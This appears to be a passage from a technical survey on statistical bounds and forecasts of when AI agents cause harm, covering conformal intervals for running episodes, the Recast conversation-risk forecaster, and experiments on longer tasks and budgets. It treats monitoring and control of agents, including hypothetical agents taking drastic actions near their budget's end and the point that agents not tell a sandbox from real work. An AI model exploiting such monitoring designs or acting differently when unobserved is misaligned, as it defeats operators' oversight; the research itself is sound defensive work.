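No later work appears to have extended these joint regions to censored sequences. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Business Process Executions with Neural Temporal Point Processes* (2026) applies the same kind of model to business process logs, which resemble agent logs in form. It presents the model's own predictive distribution as a source of calibrated uncertainty. But regions taken directly from such a model can be unreliable if the model is wrong or has too little training data, which is why Dheur and colleagues added conformal calibration.

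## Bounds for episodes under way and for longer tasks

A point-process model can update its forecast after every event in a log. A lower bound on the time to harm is harder to update, because its coverage is an average over all episodes from their first step. Episodes still running at step 50 are a much smaller and often riskier group.

### Who is left at step 50

Suppose an operator has run 1,000 calibration episodes with a budget of 100 steps each. The task was feasible in 900 of them and infeasible in 100, but nothing known at the start distinguishes the two types.

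| | Feasible | Infeasible | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes at the start | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harm by step 50 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Completion or safe stop by step 50 | 885 | 10 | 895 |
| Still running after step 50 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Harm in steps 51 to 99 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Harm comes before step 100 in 45 of the 1,000 episodes, so a bound of 100 steps is valid at α = 0.05. But the bound holds for only 67% of the 90 episodes still running after step 50, because 30 of them end in harm before step 100. Most of the feasible tasks have finished by step 50, so the share of infeasible tasks among running episodes has risen from 10% to 89%.

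With F(t) as the cumulative incidence of harm and U as the step at which an episode ends, the chance of harm by step t for an episode still running after step s is

(F(t) − F(s)) / P(U > s).

In the example, this is (0.045 − 0.015)/0.09, or one third.

The original bound can also be too early. The agent with a constant harm hazard of 0.01 and a completion hazard of 0.09 has a bound of 22 at α = 0.09. An episode still running after step 50 has passed that bound, but its hazards are the same as at the start, so its new bound is 50 + 22 = 72.

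### Intervals that use the history so far

By step 50, the operator can also predict from the log of the first fifty steps, which can help a great deal when the features known at the start are uninformative. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*, show two standard simulations in which 90% lower bounds are close to zero even when computed from the true distribution given the starting features.

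Their method predicts the event time T for cases that are still event-free at a chosen time τ, using the history Z up to τ. The target is

P(T ∈ C(Z) | T > τ) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(Z) is the prediction interval. The method has four steps.

1. Fix τ and split the past cases at random into a training half and a calibration half.
2. On the training half, fit a model of the event time given the history up to τ, and a model of G, the probability that a record lasts to a given time. G may depend on everything recorded up to that time.
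3. Form candidate intervals from the model's quantiles, running from the 1 − θ quantile to the θ quantile. A larger θ gives a wider interval.
4. On the calibration half, take the cases with an observed event after τ and weight each by 1/G at its event time. Choose the smallest θ for which the weighted share of events inside the intervals is at least 1 − α.

With probability at least 1 − ε over the data, coverage among the event-free cases is at least

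1 − α − r/(s × η²) − (√(ln(1/ε)/2) + κ) / (s × η × √n).

Here r is the error in the estimate of G, s is the share of cases still event-free at τ, η is a lower limit on the chance of observing an event, n is the number of calibration cases and κ is an unspecified positive constant. Coverage approaches the target in large samples if the estimate of G approaches G. An operator can't compute the guaranteed coverage because κ is unknown, and the margin is large when few cases are still event-free at τ. In the example, s is 0.09. With 1,000 calibration episodes and ε = 0.05, the last term is then over 43 percentage points even if no logs are lost.

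The intervals did much better than this in simulations with 1,000 cases, of which 32% to 54% were censored. Coverage was close to the 90% target at all three prediction times. The median interval was shorter than with methods that used only the starting features, by 5% to 23% at the second prediction time and 34% to 75% at the third. Intervals issued at the start covered too many of the remaining cases at the later times. Recalibrating them on the remaining cases, still without the history, gave too little coverage in one of the two setups. Further tests suggested that using the history in the censoring model kept coverage near the target and that using it in the prediction model made the intervals shorter.

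Wang and colleagues also built 80% intervals for 929 patients with colon cancer and 312 with liver disease. For patients alive at year five, the median interval was 13% to 60% shorter in the colon cancer group and 9% to 22% shorter in the liver disease group. Estimated coverage was close to 80%, but over half the records were censored, so the coverage estimate also relies on a censoring model.

*Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) also calibrates at a chosen time and is designed for many measurements taken at irregular intervals. Both methods predict the time of a single event, and Wang and colleagues list competing risks as future work.

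### Still running, not merely unharmed

When an episode can end in several ways, the condition T > τ selects the wrong group, because a completed episode still counts as "not yet harmed" at every later step. In the example, 985 episodes have caused no harm by step 50, and 30 of them (3%) cause harm later. Those 30 all come from the 90 episodes still running, so the rate among running episodes is 33%. A bound calibrated on the 985 could have the guaranteed coverage and still badly mislead an operator watching a running episode.

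The right condition is U > τ, meaning that nothing has ended the episode yet. *FastJM* (2026), which describes software for predicting competing events from repeated measurements, uses this condition in its formula for the risk of one cause.

The weights also need to change. Wang and colleagues calibrate only on cases with an observed event. If the operator labeled completions as censored, the 30 harmed episodes would have to be weighted to represent all 90.

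When every budget reaches the horizon and no logs are lost, a simpler adaptation works. It is derived here from ordinary split conformal prediction and has not been published. The operator keeps only the calibration episodes still running after step 50 and calibrates on them as for a bound issued at the start under a common budget. The prediction model can use anything logged in the first 50 steps. A new episode still running after step 50 is exchangeable with the 90 kept episodes, so the same guarantee holds. For a single bound at α = 0.05, the threshold is the fourth-earliest of the 30 harms. If the first four came at steps 51, 53, 54 and 57, the bound is 57 instead of 100.

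At α = 0.01, this requires 99 episodes that are still running after step 50. If only 9% last that long, the operator has to start about 1,100.

The rule for when to update a bound has to be set in advance. If an operator requests a new bound whenever an agent looks suspicious, the new bound applies to suspicious episodes, and calibration on all running episodes doesn't guarantee coverage for them. A rule such as "update at the first blocked attempt" is fine if the calibration sample consists of episodes at their own first blocked attempt.

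Each update also adds its own errors. With α = 0.05 both at the start and at step 50, up to 5% of all episodes get a wrong first bound, and up to 5% of the 9% still running at step 50 get a wrong second one. At most 5.45% of all episodes therefore have at least one wrong bound.

### Forecasting when a conversation turns unsafe

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes Recast, a system that predicts when a chat between a user and a language model will first become unsafe. Recast updates its forecast after every turn, using only the text of the chat and without access to the model's internal state.

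After each turn, Recast gives separate probabilities that the conversation will become unsafe in exactly one, two or three turns, or not within three turns. A text encoder turns each exchange into a vector. Recast's network combines recent exchanges with relevant earlier ones, tracks how the combination changes from turn to turn, and predicts from the whole sequence. If the probability of harm within three turns exceeds a threshold, Recast issues a warning.

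Lin and colleagues trained Recast on 10,000 conversations, half harmful and half benign, in seven categories of risk. Some of the benign ones discuss the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones, so the outcome can't be predicted from the topic alone. In tests, Recast gave early warning of 88.3% of the safety failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. Raising the warning threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut false alarms from 18.6% to 9.8%, but reduced early warnings from 91.8% to 85.7% and the average notice from 3.32 turns to 2.07.

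Most warnings could still be false in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 conversations turned unsafe and the same rates held, Recast would correctly flag about 88 of those and raise false alarms in about 1,218 of the others.

Lin and colleagues state no coverage guarantee and do not model competing endings. The outcome "not within three turns" includes both a conversation that ends harmlessly and one that turns unsafe at the fourth turn. This is enough for a three-turn warning, but the forecast can't show whether an agent is about to finish the task or to stop safely.

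An operator could add a guarantee by calibrating the warning threshold, though nobody appears to have published this for Recast. Suppose 99 held-out conversations turned unsafe. The operator records the highest risk score each reached before the unsafe turn and sets the threshold at the tenth-smallest of these scores. At least 90% of new unsafe conversations should trigger a warning before the unsafe turn. To get at least two turns' notice, the operator would leave out each conversation's score from the last turn before the unsafe one. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and it no longer holds if attackers change tactics.

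### Checking the hazard as logs accumulate

An operator may also want to re-estimate an agent's hazards every day as new episodes finish. An ordinary 95% confidence band is valid for only one look at the data, and repeated looks raise the chance of an error. Musta and Patilea (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data*, construct bands that stay valid for any number of looks once the sample is large enough.

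The simulations used streams of a million records, with the bands checked 40 times, starting at 10,000 records. Ordinary bands excluded part of the true curve at some point in about half of the streams. The recommended bands did so in at most 0.3% of streams in the main design, but they were about 1.7 to 2.1 times as wide.

Musta and Patilea state that the method applies to competing risks after the analyst relabels the events so that harm is the event of interest. The result is a band for the cause-specific hazard. A survival curve computed from that hazard alone would again give the hypothetical risk. The simulations do not include competing events.

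These "anytime" bands remain valid as completed records accumulate, but they don't solve the problem of updating a bound at step 50 of a running episode. The records must also arrive in an order unrelated to their outcomes. If an operator adds episodes as they finish, the quick ones come first. Adding them in the order they started avoids this, but the operator must then wait to add each one until it has had time to use its whole budget. Constructing bands that can use unfinished records remains an open problem.

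### Why success on longer tasks doesn't reveal the hazard

A bound for longer tasks requires the hazard at steps that the old tasks never reached. It is tempting to read this from existing data on tasks of different lengths. METR's time-horizon curves, for example, plot an agent's success rate against the time a human would need for each task. A typical curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls.

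Zhao makes precise the earlier point that differences between tasks can hide how the hazard changes within them. During a task, the hazard falls if its shape parameter k < 1, stays constant if k = 1 and rises if k > 1. If tasks differ in difficulty, any k of at least β can produce exactly the same curve. With β = 0.8, falling, constant and rising hazards all fit equally well, no matter how many tasks there are.

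Repeated runs can separate them, because under Zhao's model the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is S(2^(1/k) × t), which depends on k. The figures below are for β = 0.8 and tasks of length h.

| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Both of two runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

If the hazard rises, success depends more on the task and less on luck, so two runs of the same task have the same outcome more often. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. The estimates suggested a rising hazard for five leading models in the older of two data releases.

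Even repeated runs show the hazard within a task only under what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Final results are usually not enough to test this assumption, because they don't record how far each run got. For example, if 87% of runs complete a 24-step task and 10% complete a 48-step task, one falling curve fits both figures, even if only 72% of the long runs got through their first 24 steps.

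### Four experiments on the same first steps

Zhao tested the assumption on a task where every step can be checked. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. The short version is the first half of the long version, with the same numbers. Each of the four preregistered experiments ran each of 100 new instances eight times at each length.

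| Experiment | Model and settings | Lengths | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
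| Second model | gpt-oss-20b, recommended settings | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, but only 573 of 800 did when the task had 48 steps. If the prefix assumption held, the task's length would make no difference to these steps, and each instance would be equally likely to do better in either version. Zhao randomly flipped the signs of the differences between versions to see how often chance would produce an average that large, and rejected the assumption in all four experiments. In the decomposition, this comparison was only part of a preregistered test.

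With Qwen3-8B under the recommended settings, most of the loss came just before the end of the short task. In the replication, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

Most of this effect came from the longer input. In the decomposition, lengthening the lists reduced the score by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more values reduced it by another 1.3 points, which is within the range of chance, and an added instruction seemed to help by 3.3 points. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for only about half of the loss, and asking for more values also had a clear effect. Some of that model's long runs gave no readable answer, but the loss was at least 22.8 points even when all of them were counted as correct.

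The experiments used two open models and one kind of arithmetic, with no tools and no opportunity for harm. They measured failure at the task, so they don't show that harm would also become more likely at the early steps of a longer task.

### Extending a harm bound to longer tasks

They do show that an operator can't take the prefix assumption for granted. Suppose harm occurs in 5% of 30-step tasks, and agents always use all 30 steps. If the second half of a 60-step task carries the same risk as the first, harm occurs in 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the longer tasks. If the longer task also doubles the hazard at every step, harm occurs in about 18.5% of them. Harm by step 30 would then be close to 10%, so a bound of 30 at α = 0.05 would fail even on the steps that the short tasks covered.

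The hazard of harm could also be lower in a longer task, which might give the agent more legitimate work to do before it gets stuck. A longer task might instead confuse the agent and lead it to try things it shouldn't. Nobody appears to have measured which happens.

An operator could adapt Zhao's design to test this by running the same tasks in a short and a long version and comparing how often harm has occurred by a fixed checkpoint. The checkpoint should come before an agent can finish the short version, because completions would otherwise lower the harm rate in that version alone. The test is weak when harms are rare. With 800 runs of each version, doubling a 1% harm rate would mean 16 harms instead of 8, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about five.

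Another option is to split long tasks into short ones. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long task separately, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model's failure rates fell back to those of the short task. For an agent, someone would have to check the intermediate result, and each part would have to resemble the tasks in the calibration sample. The risks also add up, so two parts with a 5% risk each could together cause harm in up to 10% of cases.

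### Changing the budget

Even for the same task, a bound may not transfer to a different budget if the agent knows how many attempts remain. Bouke points out that transferring estimates then requires a model of how the hazards change with the budget.

Suppose an agent with an impossible task has a harm hazard of 0.2% per step, which rises to 2% in the last five steps of its budget as it takes more drastic actions to get a result. The episode ends only when harm occurs or the budget runs out.

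| Budget the agent knows | Harm by step 20 | Harm by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 40 steps | 3.9% | 15.7% |

An operator with logs from the 40-step budget might cut the budget to 20 steps as a precaution, expecting harm in 3.9% of episodes. The actual rate would be 12.3%. The cut would still reduce total harm, but by much less than the operator expected.

Published evaluations rarely make clear whether the agent knows its budget. Of the 102 in Bouke's audit, 90 leave this unclear, five disclose the budget to the agent, three don't, two disclose it in part, and the question doesn't apply to the other two. Bouke proposes an experiment that varies the budget, discloses it to some agents but not others, and tests whether the estimated hazards predict harm under budgets left out of the analysis. Until someone runs it, it is safer to recalibrate whenever the budget or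 its disclosure changes.

### When the bound changes its own data

Using a bound also changes the logs available for the next calibration. The agent with hazards of 0.01 and 0.09 has a bound of 7 at α = 0.05. If a person takes over every episode that reaches step 7, 4.7% of episodes will have ended in harm by then and 53% will still be running.

If the operator logs these takeovers as harmless endings, the next calibration data include harm in only 4.7% of episodes. That is below 5%, so the highest possible bound passes. The operator then stops the takeovers, and harm rises towards 10%. The following calibration restores the bound of 7, and the cycle can start again.

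The cycle comes from mislabeling the takeovers. A takeover at a bound set before the start works like a budget, since it doesn't depend on how the episode is going. The operator should therefore record a budget of six steps for these episodes. From these logs, the operator can then learn that the bound should be lower than 7, but not that it could be higher, even if a new version of the agent is much safer.

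Takeovers triggered by an updated forecast are harder to handle because they depend on the episode's history. Wang and colleagues allow this kind of censoring, but not if a person stops every episode with a high forecast, because then no comparable episodes continue.

A reserved sample avoids both problems. The operator picks a random tenth of episodes before they start and lets them run to the full budget in a sandbox, with no takeovers. Out of 1,000 episodes, this gives 100 for calibration, enough for an ordinary unweighted bound at α = 0.05. The agent must not be able to tell the sandbox from real work, or the reserved episodes will no longer represent the others.
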